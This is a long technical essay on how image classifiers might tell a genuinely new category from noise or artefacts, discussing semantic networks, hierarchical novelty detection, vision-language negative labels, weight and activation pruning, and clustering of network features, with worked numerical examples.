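A hair on a scanner's glass leaves the same mark on every page. If the mark dominates the features, the affected images form a tight, distinct and quickly growing cluster that would pass MINAS's tests and that DBSCAN would also find. The Bayesian odds in favor of a new category would be enormous, because the calculation assumes that noise is spread evenly and the hair always appears in the same place. The algorithms are right in a sense, because the hair is a repeatable pattern, but nothing in their input shows that the owner wants to clean the glass rather than add a category.

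Even static, which never repeats, can form a cluster once a network has turned it into features. For example, one feature might be the average brightness of an image. Over 784 random pixels between 0 and 1, this average has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of only 0.01, so every square of static gets almost the same value. Any feature that averages over a large area behaves similarly. Squares more than 10 units apart in pixel space can therefore be very close together in feature space, and MINAS would accept them as a new class.

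The minimum description length test can help here, because a template for static saves no bits, however tightly the features cluster. A group of As would pass the test, but so would the hair. Checking the pixels for repetition can therefore rule out random static, but not a persistent artefact such as the hair.

Rare categories have the opposite problem, because they can appear too few times to be recognized. If the 1,000 rare varieties in Feldman's example were new categories, only about 19 would appear four or more times among the 10,000 images. If two similar images were enough, about 264 would qualify. But with so many earlier images, by the Bayesian calculation above, the odds are about 400 to 1 that two similar strange images are both noise.

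If a system kept strange inputs for longer, rare categories would have more time to accumulate examples, but the system would also collect more noise, and more inputs would resemble each other by chance. Rare categories are also harder for SimGCD because the term that spreads its predictions evenly favours categories of similar size. He and colleagues list imbalanced data as a separate problem setting with its own methods.

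Better knowledge of what categories tend to look like would reduce the number of examples needed, as a vocabulary of strokes did for description length. The odds calculated for a single strange image were based on the assumption that a new category predicts its features no better than noise does. If a system with such knowledge found an A 100 times more probable as a new symbol than as random pixels, the odds of a new category would rise from 1:2 to about 49:1 after that single example.

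## How a network of related concepts could separate the two

The digit reader could accept the letter A as a new symbol after a single example if it had information about what symbols tend to look like. A semantic network can store this information as a graph whose nodes are concepts and whose links are relations such as "is a" and "has".

### Concepts and spreading activation

The psychologists Allan Collins and Ross Quillian proposed in 1969 that human memory works like such a graph. In their model, "canary" links to "bird", and "bird" links to "animal". Each property is stored at the most general node it applies to, so "is yellow" belongs to canary, "has wings" to bird and "has skin" to animal. Confirming that a canary has skin means following two links, and people did take longer to verify such sentences than to verify "a canary is yellow". The structure also lets someone who learns only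 that a hoopoe is a bird infer that it has wings and skin.

Collins and Elizabeth Loftus developed the theory further in 1975. Activating one concept also activates the concepts associated with it, though less strongly, according to Macmillan's textbook page *Spreading Activation*. Suppose a concept starts with an activation of 1 and half of the activation passes along each link. Activating "canary" gives 0.5 to bird and 0.25 to animal, while activating "salmon" gives 0.5 to fish and another 0.25 to animal. The activation from both meets at animal, the category that canaries and salmon share.

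In an image recognizer, activation would start from the picture. Detectors for fur or eyes would activate property nodes, which would activate the concepts linked to them.

### A furred egg of the wrong colour

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Neural Categories*, on the site Read the Sequences, uses two invented kinds of object to explain what a category node does. Bleggs are typically blue, egg-shaped and furred, glow in the dark and contain vanadium. Rubes are typically red, cube-shaped and smooth, don't glow and contain palladium. Each of the five properties has a node, whose activation is positive for the blegg version and negative for the rube version.

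One of his networks links every property directly to every other, while another links each property only to a central category node. With five properties, the first network has ten links and the second has five. With a hundred properties, the first has 4,950 and the second has 100. The central node collects activation from the properties already observed and passes it to those not yet observed.

Suppose an object is furred and egg-shaped but reddish purple, which Yudkowsky represents as a colour activation of −2/3. The fully linked network settles on the prediction that the object glows and contains vanadium. The network with a category node makes the same prediction. With equal weights, the node receives 1 + 1 − 2/3 = 4/3, so it classifies the object as a blegg.

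The network has assigned the odd combination to the nearest category. To flag it, the network would need a further step that compares each observed property with the category's prediction. Here the predicted colour is 1 and the observed colour is −2/3, while texture and shape match perfectly. An object that barely activated any property, as static might, would leave the category node near zero and produce no prediction. But a furred cube would also leave the node at zero, because its two properties cancel out, so a value near zero can mean either no evidence or conflicting evidence.

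Yudkowsky also doubts that people would notice that sea-blue objects never glowed if those objects were scattered among a hundred other bleggs and rubes. They might notice if they were shown twenty sea-blue objects together and the light was switched off. So a category node helps with things that differ a lot from the known kinds, but subtle new kinds may still need to be grouped together to be noticed.

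### Familiar in general, unfamiliar in particular

Weinshall, Hermansky and colleagues (2008), in *Beyond Novelty Detection*, based a test on this kind of structure. They call an event "incongruent" if a general classifier gives it a much higher probability than the more specific classifiers do. Zweig, Eshar and Weinshall (2009), in *Identification of Novel Classes in Object Class Recognition*, contrast this with the usual practice of calling an input novel because it fits no model. They first look for a level of description at which the input is highly probable, and only then check whether the specific classifiers reject it.

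The main argument for using related concepts is that a new animal should match general nodes such as "object", "animal" and "furred" but no specific one, while static should match nothing. Here are some invented activations for a system that recognizes dogs and cats. Each node has a separate score between 0 and 1, so the scores don't have to add up to 1 as softmax probabilities do.

| Node | Known dog | Unseen mammal | Blurred dog | Static |
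|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| Animal | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.02 |
| Furred | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 0.08 |
| Dog | 0.96 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Cat | 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.01 |
| Animal minus the higher of dog and cat | 0.02 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.01 |

The unseen mammal produces a large gap between the scores of the general and specific nodes. The known dog and the static both produce a tiny gap, because both scores are high for the dog and low for the static. The system therefore also needs the general score to tell those two apart. Unlike the scores in an ordinary detector, the gap and the general score together distinguish the new animal from the static using a single image.

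The column for static is correct only if the general nodes stay inactive, which is not guaranteed. An "animal" node that learned only to separate animals from vehicles could respond strongly to static, as digit classifiers do. To avoid this, it would also need training on pictures of other things and on pictures that contain no object.

### The blurred dog

The blurred dog has nearly the same pattern as the unseen mammal. Blur removes the fine detail that distinguishes dogs from other mammals but leaves the rough outline of an animal, so the system would wrongly report a new kind of animal.

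Dietterich and Guyer expected new objects and blurred objects to affect a network's features in much the same way, and their measurements were consistent with this. For the photograph their detector ranked as most novel, features contributed less than usual to the top logit, and about 83 percent of that shortfall came from familiar features that were weak or missing. Their blurring also kept the object's boundary intact, so general nodes that respond to outlines might well stay active.

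Blur lowered the "furred" score in the table, so a low score is a hint that an image is blurred. But a hairless new animal would also have a low score.

A better clue would be the difference between missing evidence and contrary evidence. If the unseen mammal has visible hooves, they count against "dog", whereas the blurred dog's feet are not evidence for or against it. *Neural Categories* can represent this difference because its properties can be negative as well as zero. *Zoom Out*, a blog post on interpreting networks, describes a similar distinction for a classifier with one output for cats and another for dogs. If the classifier was also trained on pictures without either animal, outputs of (0, 0) could mean "neither" and (0.5, 0.5) could mean "ambiguous". A hoofed mammal should give (0, 0) and a blurred dog something closer to (0.5, 0.5). Heavy blur would lower both outputs, though,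 so the system would probably still need a separate measure of image quality, like the one in Wang's method for damaged images.

The mistake is also less harmful than it looks, because "an animal, kind unclear" correctly describes the blurred dog, and a person who gets that answer can take another photograph.

### Why one example might be enough

In the calculation for a single strange image, the odds of a new category versus noise were about 1 to 2, because the Bayesian prior on new clusters allowed a new category to have any features. Knowledge of how categories vary changes that prior.

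Suppose the system records ten yes-or-no properties. Nearly all the mammals it knows share eight of them, such as having fur, two eyes and four limbs. The other two, say stripes and horns, vary freely from one species to another. A new mammal should then have each of the eight shared properties with a probability of about 0.95, and each of the others with a probability of 0.5. A strange image shows all eight shared properties, with stripes and no horns. The probability of this pattern is

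- 0.95⁸ × 0.5² ≈ 0.17 if the image shows a new mammal
- 0.5¹⁰ ≈ 0.001 if noise switches each property on or off at random

The pattern is about 170 times more probable for a new mammal than for noise, so the odds in favour of a new category rise from 1:2 to about 85:1.

The system could not learn from dogs alone which properties animals share. It has to see many species to learn that stripes vary between them but the number of eyes doesn't. The same knowledge helps answer the objection that one image can't show that a category repeats. Because animals come in species, a single new animal is good evidence that others like it exist, although it might be a one-off, such as a dog in a costume. To treat the letter A the same way, the system would need to know that symbols usually consist of a few touching strokes and that writers use them repeatedly. Ten digits provide little evidence for learning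 this.

The factor of 170 also relies on the generous assumption that noise activates each property at random, as if by a separate coin toss. Real static would tend to activate the same detectors every time, and if these happened to include fur, eyes and limbs, the calculation would be badly wrong.

### Attaching a new class to the nearest branch

In *Hierarchical Novelty Detection for Visual Object Recognition*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) built classifiers that place a new object in a hierarchy. They took the hierarchy from WordNet, a database of English words that records which concepts are kinds of other concepts. If the system knows some breeds of cat and dog, it should label an unfamiliar breed of cat "new cat" and a pika "new animal".

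In their top-down method, every general class has its own small classifier, which chooses among the classes directly below it. The image starts at the top and moves down until it reaches a known class or a classifier is too unsure to choose. To measure this, the method computes how far the *n* probabilities p(k) are from equal:

D = Σₖ (1/n) log[(1/n) / p(k)]

If the animal classifier gives dog 0.95 and cat 0.05, D is 0.83. If it gives them 0.6 and 0.4, D is only 0.02. With a threshold of 0.5, the first image would move on to "dog", and the second would stop and be labeled "new animal". Each classifier learns to spread its probabilities evenly over unfamiliar images by training on known classes from elsewhere in the hierarchy. For example, the cat classifier learns to give all cat breeds equal probability when the picture shows a dog.

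The other method puts all the known classes into one softmax and adds a "new" class under each general class. There are no pictures of new classes to train on, so Lee and colleagues remove parts of the hierarchy and use the pictures of the removed classes instead. When they remove "Persian cat", its pictures serve as examples of "new cat", and when they remove "cat", the same pictures serve as examples of "new animal". A combined version feeds the probabilities from the top-down classifiers into this softmax.

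The scoring is strict because an answer for a new class counts as correct only if it names the closest general class. The table shows how often the combined method did this when the researchers adjusted it to get 50 percent of the images from known classes right. The baseline is an earlier hierarchical classifier that they adapted to the task.

| Dataset | Known classes | New classes | Baseline | Combined method |
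|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 1,000 | about 16,000 | 10.9% | 18.8% |
| Animals with Attributes 2 | 40 | 10 | 36.8% | 53.6% |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds | 150 | 50 | 40.4% | 43.3% |

Accuracy under 19 percent on ImageNet is low, but the hierarchy has 396 general classes, and a wrong answer can still be informative if it names a class that is slightly too general. The method does much better with a small hierarchy of animals. A serious drawback in every row is that half of the known images also get the wrong label.

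*Interpretable Image Recognition with Hierarchical Prototypes* (2019) describes a network that also classifies at each level and checks for new classes at the fine levels. It detected new classes with an average accuracy of 73.7 percent.

Lee and colleagues did not test noise, and their design has no category for it. In the softmax version, the known and "new" classes share all the probability, so static must be assigned to one of them. In the top-down version, the top classifier is never trained to give uncertain predictions, because every known class lies below it and none can serve as an example of an outsider. Even if static did stop there, it would get the same label as a real object from an unknown branch. To separate the two, the hierarchy would need a node above "object" that also covers images without objects.

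### Ten thousand words for everything else

Models that match images to text cover many more concepts. CLIP, the best known, turns an image and a phrase into vectors that align closely if the phrase fits the image. A user can classify an image by supplying a list of class names and choosing the one whose vector aligns best with the image's.

Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Label Guided OOD Detection with Pretrained Vision-Language Models*, add 10,000 "negative labels" to that list. Their method, NegLabel, takes nouns and adjectives from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the names of the known classes. If h is the image's vector and eᵢ the vector of a label, the score is

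S = Σ_known exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) / [Σ_known exp(cos(h, eᵢ)/τ) + Σ_negative exp(cos(h, eⱼ)/τ)]

with τ = 0.01. The small τ magnifies small differences. If "dog" matches an image at 0.30 and the only competing word matches it at 0.25, S is 0.993. If the best known label matches at 0.22 and the word "fern" at 0.28, S is 0.002, and the method flags the image as unfamiliar.

With ImageNet's thousand classes as the known ones, Jiang and colleagues tested four unfamiliar collections, of plants, two kinds of scenes and textures. Their results show how much the choice of words contributes:

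| Words added to the known labels | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (an earlier method) | 0.908 |
| 10,000 random WordNet words | 0.920 |
| 10,000 words least similar to the known labels | 0.942 |
| The true names of the unfamiliar classes | 0.969 |

At the usual threshold, NegLabel accepted 25 percent of the unfamiliar images as known, against 44 percent for the earlier method. It also worked well on familiar objects in an unfamiliar style. When the known images were sketches, its AUROC was 0.936, while the earlier method's fell to 0.823. The score adds up all the known labels, so mistaking a husky for a malamute does no harm. For the same reason, it should tolerate a blurred dog fairly well, as long as the picture still looks more like some known animal than like anything else.

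NegLabel's results are good evidence for the value of prior knowledge but weak evidence for semantic networks, because the method uses WordNet as a word list without using the links between words. Titles of Wikipedia articles also gave reasonable results as the word list. In addition, CLIP had probably encountered most of the supposedly new categories during training, so what the method detects is outside its list of known categories but may not be new to the model.

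The four unfamiliar collections include textures but no static, and the formula doesn't handle static consistently.

Suppose that a square of static matched every word equally badly. The 1,000 known labels would then have 1,000 of 11,000 equal shares, for a score of 0.09, which suggests that the image is unfamiliar. But by default, NegLabel splits the negative labels into 100 groups, scores the image against each group and averages the results to limit the effect of chance matches. Each group has only 100 words, so the same image scores 1,000/1,100, or 0.91.

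The similarities themselves may be more useful than the score, because the formula discards their overall level, much as softmax does with logits. Jiang and colleagues note that CLIP's similarities are typically around 0.3 for a matching image and label and around 0.1 for a mismatched pair. A new object should match some word in a large vocabulary at close to 0.3, while static might match none. Static might instead match the word "static", which would be even better because the system could then identify the problem.

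Later work has found faults in the word lists. *NegRefine* (2025) points out that CLIP tends to score specific labels higher than general ones. If "dog" is a known class and "dachshund" is among the negative labels, a picture of a dachshund may be wrongly classed as unfamiliar. WordNet also contains many names of people and places, and too many of them are chosen as negative labels. WordNet's links could prevent the first fault, since they record that a dachshund is a dog.

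### Detecting objects of any kind

The "object" node could come from a generic object detector, which draws boxes around anything that looks like a separate thing, whatever its class. A box that fits no known class might then contain an object from a new category, and an image without boxes might be noise. Scoring each box separately, as Dietterich and Guyer recommended, would also keep a familiar object from hiding a new one.

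The difficulty comes from the training data, because people usually draw boxes only around the classes on their list, and ordinary training treats the rest of the picture as background. A detector can therefore learn to ignore unlisted objects that it should find. *NegAS* (2026) uses negative labels in object detection, so that a vision-language model's vocabulary helps to judge individual objects instead of whole images. This helps to decide what is in a box, but a detector that draws boxes on static would still produce false candidates.

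### Whether ordinary networks learn the hierarchy anyway

A network might learn the hierarchy without being given it. In *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018) studied how a network learns which properties belong to which items. Their network has three layers and only linear units, which makes its learning simple enough to solve exactly.

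A version of their example has four items: a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose. All four grow, the animals move, the plants have roots, and each item has one property of its own (flying, swimming, bark or petals). Singular value decomposition, a standard technique, splits this table of items and properties into separate patterns, each with a strength *s*. The strongest pattern, at 2.65, is what all the items share. The distinction between animals and plants has a strength of 1.73, and the distinctions between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a strength of 1.

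If the network starts with a small strength ε for each pattern, the time it takes to learn one is about

t = (τ/s) ln(s/ε)

where τ sets the overall speed of learning. With ε = 0.01, the network learns to separate animals from plants after about 3.0τ and a canary from a salmon after about 4.6τ. In a network with only one layer of weights, the division by *s* disappears, and the times are 5.2τ and 4.6τ. So depth makes the network learn broad distinctions first. Saxe and colleagues show that hierarchical data generally gives broad distinctions greater strength, and earlier simulations of nonlinear networks had found the same order of learning.

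The network also places items along an axis for each distinction. Saxe and colleagues note that a rose, being neither a bird nor a fish, lies near zero on the axis between them. The same formula can place a new item. In the example, an unknown animal that grows and moves but has none of the four individual properties is two thirds of the way from zero to the canary on the animal–plant axis, and at zero on the canary–salmon axis. An item with no properties is at zero on every axis. This is the pattern in the table of activations, obtained without building the nodes by hand.

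However, the network in the theory receives a list of each item's properties, so it doesn't have to find them in pixels, where static may activate property detectors by accident. It also learns only the distinctions in its data. All four items in the example grow, so the network has no axis between living and lifeless things. Similarly, a digit reader trained only on symbols doesn't learn what separates symbols from other marks.

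The theory also describes when a network can pick a category out of noise. Suppose that a dataset has N_o objects and N_f features, and that a category consists of K_o objects that tend to share K_f features. Those features are present with probability p in the category's members, and other features are present with a lower probability q. The category's coherence is

C = [(p − q)² / (q(1 − q))] × K_o K_f / √(N_o N_f)

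and the network learns the category only if C is above 1. With 1,000 objects, 1,600 features and a value of 1 for the bracket, a category of 40 objects that share 40 features has a coherence of 1.26 and is learnable. One with 20 objects and 20 features has a coherence of 0.32 and disappears in the noise. Taken literally, the formula would require a single object to have at least 1,265 of the 1,600 features to form a category by itself. A network that starts with no knowledge therefore needs repetition to learn categories in the first place, even if it can later use them to judge a single input. Whether anyone can extract the resulting graph from a network's trained weights is a separate problem.

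### Wrong and missing branches

Hierarchies contain mistakes, and WordNet organizes concepts by meaning, which doesn't always match appearance. In a top-down classifier, an error near the top affects everything below it. Lee and colleagues also warn that a class can belong to several branches at once. The classifier may then divide its probability between the branches, stop too early and report a known class as new.

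Many of these mistakes matter little for separating new categories from noise. If the hierarchy places bats under birds, the model may classify an unfamiliar bat as a "new bird", but it still classifies it as an animal and not as static. This decision depends mostly on the general nodes, which also have the most training examples. Mistakes lower in the hierarchy do more damage to the decision between known and new categories.

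A more serious objection is that such a system is most likely to discard the most unusual discoveries, because they fit no branch of the network. Suppose that it knows only mammals and vehicles and receives a microscope picture of a diatom, a single-celled alga with a glassy shell. "Animal" and "vehicle" both stay inactive, and "object" may too, in which case the system can't distinguish the diatom from static.

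One option is to add even more general nodes, such as closed outlines, symmetry and repeated parts, all of which a diatom has. Compressed size could be another, since it doesn't depend on any particular category. But any finite set of nodes will miss something, so although a strong match to general nodes is evidence of a new category, the system shouldn't treat the lack of a match as proof of noise. It could keep unmatched inputs for a while, as MINAS does, in case similar ones arrive.

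### Patterned nonsense

Some meaningless pictures do activate general nodes. A close-up of a rug activates "furred", and a picture of a dog cut into squares and shuffled still contains ears, eyes and paws. The fooling images used to test OpenMax show that an adversary can raise a chosen output almost at will. Even without an adversary, NegLabel classified 44 percent of the texture photographs as known at the usual threshold, compared with 2 percent of the plant photographs.

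The natural defence is to check whether the active nodes belong together. Fur usually comes with eyes and limbs, so the network should reject a rug as an animal even though it recognises the fur. The shuffled dog has all the right parts, so detecting it requires links that describe their arrangement, such as eyes above a mouth and legs below a body. An attacker then has to activate many linked nodes in a consistent pattern, which is harder than raising a single output but not impossible.

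Stricter checks also reject more genuinely new categories. A starfish has no eyes above a mouth and no legs below a body, so a system that had learned about animals only from mammals would treat it as more likely to be noise. Looser checks would accept the starfish, but they would also accept some symmetrical ink blots, in which people tend to see bats and moths too.

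## Pruning and clustering what a network has learned

WordNet and other hand-built hierarchies contain only the relations that somebody wrote down. A trained network may already hold similar structure in its weights, so another proposal is to extract the graph from the network itself:

1. Remove weak or redundant connections.
2. Group the remaining units or features by the strength of their connections.
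3. Record which groups are active together on familiar inputs.
4. Compare the activity of each new input with that record.

An input is probably something new if it activates whole groups in a combination not in the record, and probably noise if it activates stray features from several groups without activating any group in full.

### The procedure on eight features

Suppose a network recognizes cats, birds in flight and cars, which are equally common in its training data. Its eight features respond to eyes, a mouth, front legs, back legs, a left wing, a right wing, a front wheel and a rear wheel. Each feature is either on (1) or off (0).

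We can link every pair of features by their correlation across the training images. The front and back legs always appear together, so their correlation is 1. Eyes and front legs have a correlation of 0.5 because birds in flight show eyes but no legs. Eyes and wheels have a correlation of −1. Removing every link below 0.7 leaves four separate pairs, which we call face, legs, wings and wheels. The record then has three entries: face with legs (cat), face with wings (bird) and wheels alone (car).

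| Input | Face | Legs | Wings | Wheels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 | in the record |
| Aeroplane | 0 0 | 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 | whole groups, new combination |
| Static | 1 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 1 0 | no whole group |
| Car with its front wheel hidden | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 0 | 0 1 | no whole group |
| Fox | 1 1 | 1 1 | 0 0 | 0 0 | in the record |
| Bird flying past a car | 1 1 | 0 0 | 1 1 | 1 1 | whole groups, new combination |

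The procedure gets the first three right from a single image each but gets the other three wrong. It labels the half-hidden car as noise, the fox as a cat because the network has no feature that separates them, and the picture of two familiar objects as a new category.

Static can also complete groups by accident. Of the 256 possible patterns, 16 contain no half-active group. One of these is blank and three are in the record, so the other 12 would count as new categories. If static switches each feature on or off at random, it will produce one of those 12 nearly 5 percent of the time. Such accidents are much rarer with larger groups. With eight groups of four features, the chance that every group is entirely on or entirely off is about 1 in 17 million. Both estimates assume that static affects each feature independently, which is probably not true of real static.

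The first step should prune weak links but keep redundant features, because the procedure depends on redundancy to recognize noise. Given the left wing, for example, the right wing is redundant, so a procedure that removed redundant features would keep only one from each pair. Every group would then have a single member and could never be half active, so static would look as coherent as an aeroplane.

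### Pruning weights by their contribution

Researchers have tested parts of this procedure, mostly for other purposes. *DICE* (Sun and Li, 2021) pruned the final-layer weights of a trained classifier to make unfamiliar images easier to detect.

DICE first measures how much each feature usually contributes to each class. For feature *i* and class *k*, it averages the product of weight and activation over the training images:

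vᵢₖ = average of wᵢₖ zᵢ

The pruning method keeps the weights with the largest averages and sets the rest to zero. It then computes a familiarity score from the pruned logits, log Σₖ exp(ℓₖ), known as the energy score. This score is close to the maximum logit when that logit is much larger than the others. The original weights can still classify the images that pass the familiarity test.

Researchers prune networks because an unfamiliar image often activates many features that matter little to any class, and their small contributions together make the logit erratic. Suppose 100 features each make an independent random contribution with a variance of 0.04. The variances add up to 4, so the logit has a standard deviation of 2. Keeping only ten of those features reduces the standard deviation to 0.63. If familiar images score 4 points higher on average in both cases, the gap grows from 2 standard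 deviations to more than 6.

Real networks gain less, but Sun and Li found that pruning preserved the gap between familiar and unfamiliar images. With CIFAR-100 as the known data, the average top logit was 6.7 points higher for familiar images before pruning and 7.3 to 8.0 points higher afterwards. Removing just 10 percent of the weights improved detection considerably, but removing 99 percent made it worse.

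It matters a great deal what one removes. Sun and Li compared several ways to prune 70 percent of the final layer of an ImageNet classifier. The AUROCs are averages over four unfamiliar collections:

| Removed | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.862 |
| Weights with the lowest average contribution (DICE) | 0.908 |
| Weights closest to zero | 0.871 |
| Random weights | 0.766 |
| Random features | 0.650 |
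| Features with the smallest weights overall | 0.492 |

In the last row, removing weak units reduced detection to chance, which is a warning for the proposal. Removing the weights closest to zero helped a little. Sun and Li think this method helped less than DICE because it keeps large negative weights, which can carry noisy signals into the logits.

### Why the gains disappear for new categories

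The unfamiliar images in those tests came from other datasets, such as collections of textures and scenes. Dietterich and Guyer also tried DICE in their harder tests on held-out classes, with 90 percent of the final weights set to zero, including all the negative ones. The table repeats their maximum logit results for comparison:

| Known data | Maximum logit | DICE |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.883 | 0.868 |
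| CIFAR-100 | 0.757 | 0.738 |
| ImageNette | 0.814 | 0.771 |
| ImageNet, easier novel classes | 0.818 | 0.815 |
| ImageNet, harder novel classes | 0.732 | 0.733 |

DICE did slightly worse on four datasets and tied on the fifth. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 the differences are smaller than the variation between random splits, so the results mostly show that pruning didn't help, not that it did harm.

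The two sets of results are compatible. A picture of a house number probably activates many features that are irrelevant to every known class, and DICE silences them. A new animal activates some of the important features of known animals, and DICE keeps those. Pruning therefore helps against foreign signals but does not make a new category stand out. It also removes some of the scattered activity that the proposal's last step needs, so a system that checks for scatter should keep an unpruned copy of the network.

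Pruning by average contribution also puts rare features at risk. Suppose one training image in 500 shows a 7 with a crossbar, and a crossbar feature then adds 8 points to the logit for 7. Its average contribution is only 0.016. A feature that adds half a point to every second image has an average of 0.25, so DICE would drop the crossbar feature first. The crossed 7 would lose 8 points and might look unfamiliar. This follows from the formula rather than from an experiment. The loss would barely change an average over a whole test set, like those Sun and Li report, but it matters for a system that is supposed to notice rare things.

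### Trimming activations

DICE removes the same weights for every image. *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022) introduces ASH, which instead trims the activations of each image separately. It sets the smallest activations to zero, often 60 to 90 percent of them. One version, ASH-P, leaves the remaining activations unchanged. ASH-B gives them all the same value, chosen to preserve the original total. ASH-S multiplies them by exp(s₁/s₂), where s₁ is the sum of the activations before trimming and s₂ is the sum after.

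ASH-P reached an AUROC of 0.890 and the other two versions each reached 0.951, using the same ImageNet network and collections of unfamiliar images as Sun and Li. Djurisic and colleagues conclude that modern networks produce far more detail than classification requires. But trimming alone, as in ASH-P, accounts for less than a third of the gain over the plain energy score, so most of the gain depends on how the method adjusts the remaining activations.

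A small example shows what this does to scattered activity. Suppose two images each have six activations that add up to 10:

| | Activations | After ASH-B | After ASH-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concentrated | 5, 3, 1, 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 5, 5 | 17.5, 10.5 |
| Scattered | 2, 2, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 | 5, 5 | 24.4, 24.4 |

If we keep the top two activations and the same features survive in both images, ASH-B makes the images identical. ASH-S makes the scattered image stronger than the concentrated one, because trimming removed more of its total activation and so increased its multiplier. Whether this favors static in practice depends on which classes static's surviving features support. ASH wasn't designed to preserve the difference between concentrated and scattered activity, so it can't supply the inspection step.

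Later tests suggest that trimming can also hurt when the new categories resemble the old ones. In *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), with CIFAR-10 as the known data and CIFAR-100 as the new, DICE scored 0.770, ASH-B 0.741, ASH-S 0.791 and ASH-P 0.858. The ordinary softmax probability scored 0.872 on the same pairing in Pasarkar and Dieng's comparison. The two papers may have used different networks, so small differences mean little, but ASH-B is 13 points behind. DICE did better on house numbers, which are much less like the training images, scoring 0.900.

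*A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) added ASH-S and a related method, ReAct, to nine existing scores. ReAct caps large activations instead of removing small ones. On average, it worsened a measure of undetected errors for every score, but it moved some scores into the top-ranked group in eight settings, and ASH-S did so in four. Both methods are therefore worth trying on a particular network and dataset, but neither is a dependable first step in a general procedure.

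### Grouping neurons into clusters

The second step assumes that a trained network divides into groups. Filan (2024) tested this in *Structure and Representation in Neural Networks* by treating the network as a graph, with neurons as nodes and weights as links. The network is clusterable if it splits into groups with strong connections within them and weak connections between them.

The standard measure is the normalized cut, or n-cut. For each group, one divides the total strength of the links that leave the group by the total strength of all the links attached to its neurons, and then adds up the results:

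n-cut = Σᵢ cut(i) / vol(i)

Here vol(i) includes each internal link twice, once for the neuron at each end. A lower n-cut means a more clusterable network. Suppose the links inside each of two groups have a total strength of 9, and the links between the groups have a total strength of 2. Each group has a volume of 2 × 9 + 2 = 20, so the n-cut is 2/20 + 2/20 = 0.2. If we rearrange the same weights so that the total is 5 inside each group and 10 between them, each volume is still 20, but the n-cut rises to 10/20 + 10/20 = 1.

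An n-cut of 0.2 means little by itself, because a network with a few very strong weights may divide neatly by chance. Filan therefore compared each trained network with copies whose weights were shuffled within each layer, which keeps the sizes of the weights but destroys their arrangement. For pruned networks, Filan also made a stricter comparison by shuffling only the nonzero weights, so that the copies kept the same connections. If the real network still has a lower n-cut than these copies, the cause must be where training put the strong weights, not just which connections pruning removed.

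Trained networks were typically more clusterable than networks with random starting weights, and often more clusterable than their own shuffled copies. So at least some group structure comes from learning, but clustering might find little in the networks that were no more clusterable than their shuffled copies.

Filan then tested whether the groups have a function. One test measured a group's importance by switching it off and recording how much the network's performance fell. Another measured a group's coherence by checking whether its neurons respond consistently to the same features of the input. Both tests used random groups of the same size from the same layer as a baseline. The clustering found important and coherent groups, but not every group was important or coherent.

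The most useful result for the proposal comes from networks trained on CIFAR-10, which Filan clustered either by weights or by activations. Across five networks, groups based on activations were more coherent than random groups significantly more often than chance would predict. This favours the approach in the eight-feature example, which linked features that were active together. But coherence in this sense is a modest requirement, since a group of neurons can meet it by responding consistently to green backgrounds. A record of such groups would reflect where animals stand more than what they are.

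### Checking a pattern against the record

The third and fourth steps resemble an existing safety device, the activation-pattern monitor. After training, the monitor runs the training data through the network again and stores which neurons were on. In use, it compares each new pattern with the stored ones by Hamming distance, the number of positions where two patterns differ. If no stored pattern is close enough, the monitor warns that nothing in training supports the network's answer. In published tests, such monitors flagged a significant portion of the network's mistakes on ordinary test images and raised few false alarms.

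In the eight-feature example, the car with a hidden wheel differs from the stored car in one position, while the aeroplane and the static each differ from it in two. A monitor that tolerates one difference would accept the damaged car and flag the other two, but couldn't separate them. Checking for complete groups separates the aeroplane from the static but misclassifies the damaged car as noise. A monitor that first accepts anything close to the record, then checks the rest for whole groups, classifies all three correctly.

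The tolerance must be chosen carefully, though. Each of the three stored patterns has eight neighbours at a distance of one, so with a tolerance of one, 27 of the 256 possible patterns would pass as familiar, and so would about a tenth of random static. With a tolerance of two, the aeroplane would pass as well. A large model that works on open-ended tasks may produce new combinations all the time, so a record based on its training data might raise alarms constantly unless it stored groups at a much coarser level than single neurons.

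### Sparse autoencoders and random networks

Every feature in the example had a clear meaning, but real neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so a pattern of active neurons can be hard to interpret. Sparse autoencoders, which Ferrando and colleagues used to find features for known and unknown names, offer a way around this problem. If the examples that activate an autoencoder feature most strongly share an obvious theme, that feature looks like a good candidate for a node in a semantic network.

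An obvious theme doesn't prove that the network learned anything. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025, last revised January 2026) applied sparse autoencoders to the Pythia language models and to copies with random weights. They then tested the features with a common automated method. A language model reads examples of text on which a feature is active and writes an explanation. A language model then has to recognize, from the explanation alone, whether marked words in other text activate the feature.

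For the largest model tested, with 6.9 billion parameters, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. The explanations were far less successful for a control in which every word received fresh random numbers as its input, so the test did measure something other than learning. In smaller models, the random copies scored noticeably lower. Heap and colleagues suggest that text already has a structure in which each word or idea appears only occasionally, and that a random network may preserve or even amplify this structure, but they do not claim to have established the cause.

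The features of trained and random models did differ in how varied their strongest examples were. Heap and colleagues measured this by calculating the entropy of each feature's activity across tokens (words or parts of words). A feature that responds only to "canary" has an entropy of zero, while one that responds equally to eight kinds of bird has an entropy of 3 bits. This entropy increased in later layers of trained models but stayed lower in random models, which suggests that the random models' features mostly respond to one token or a few.

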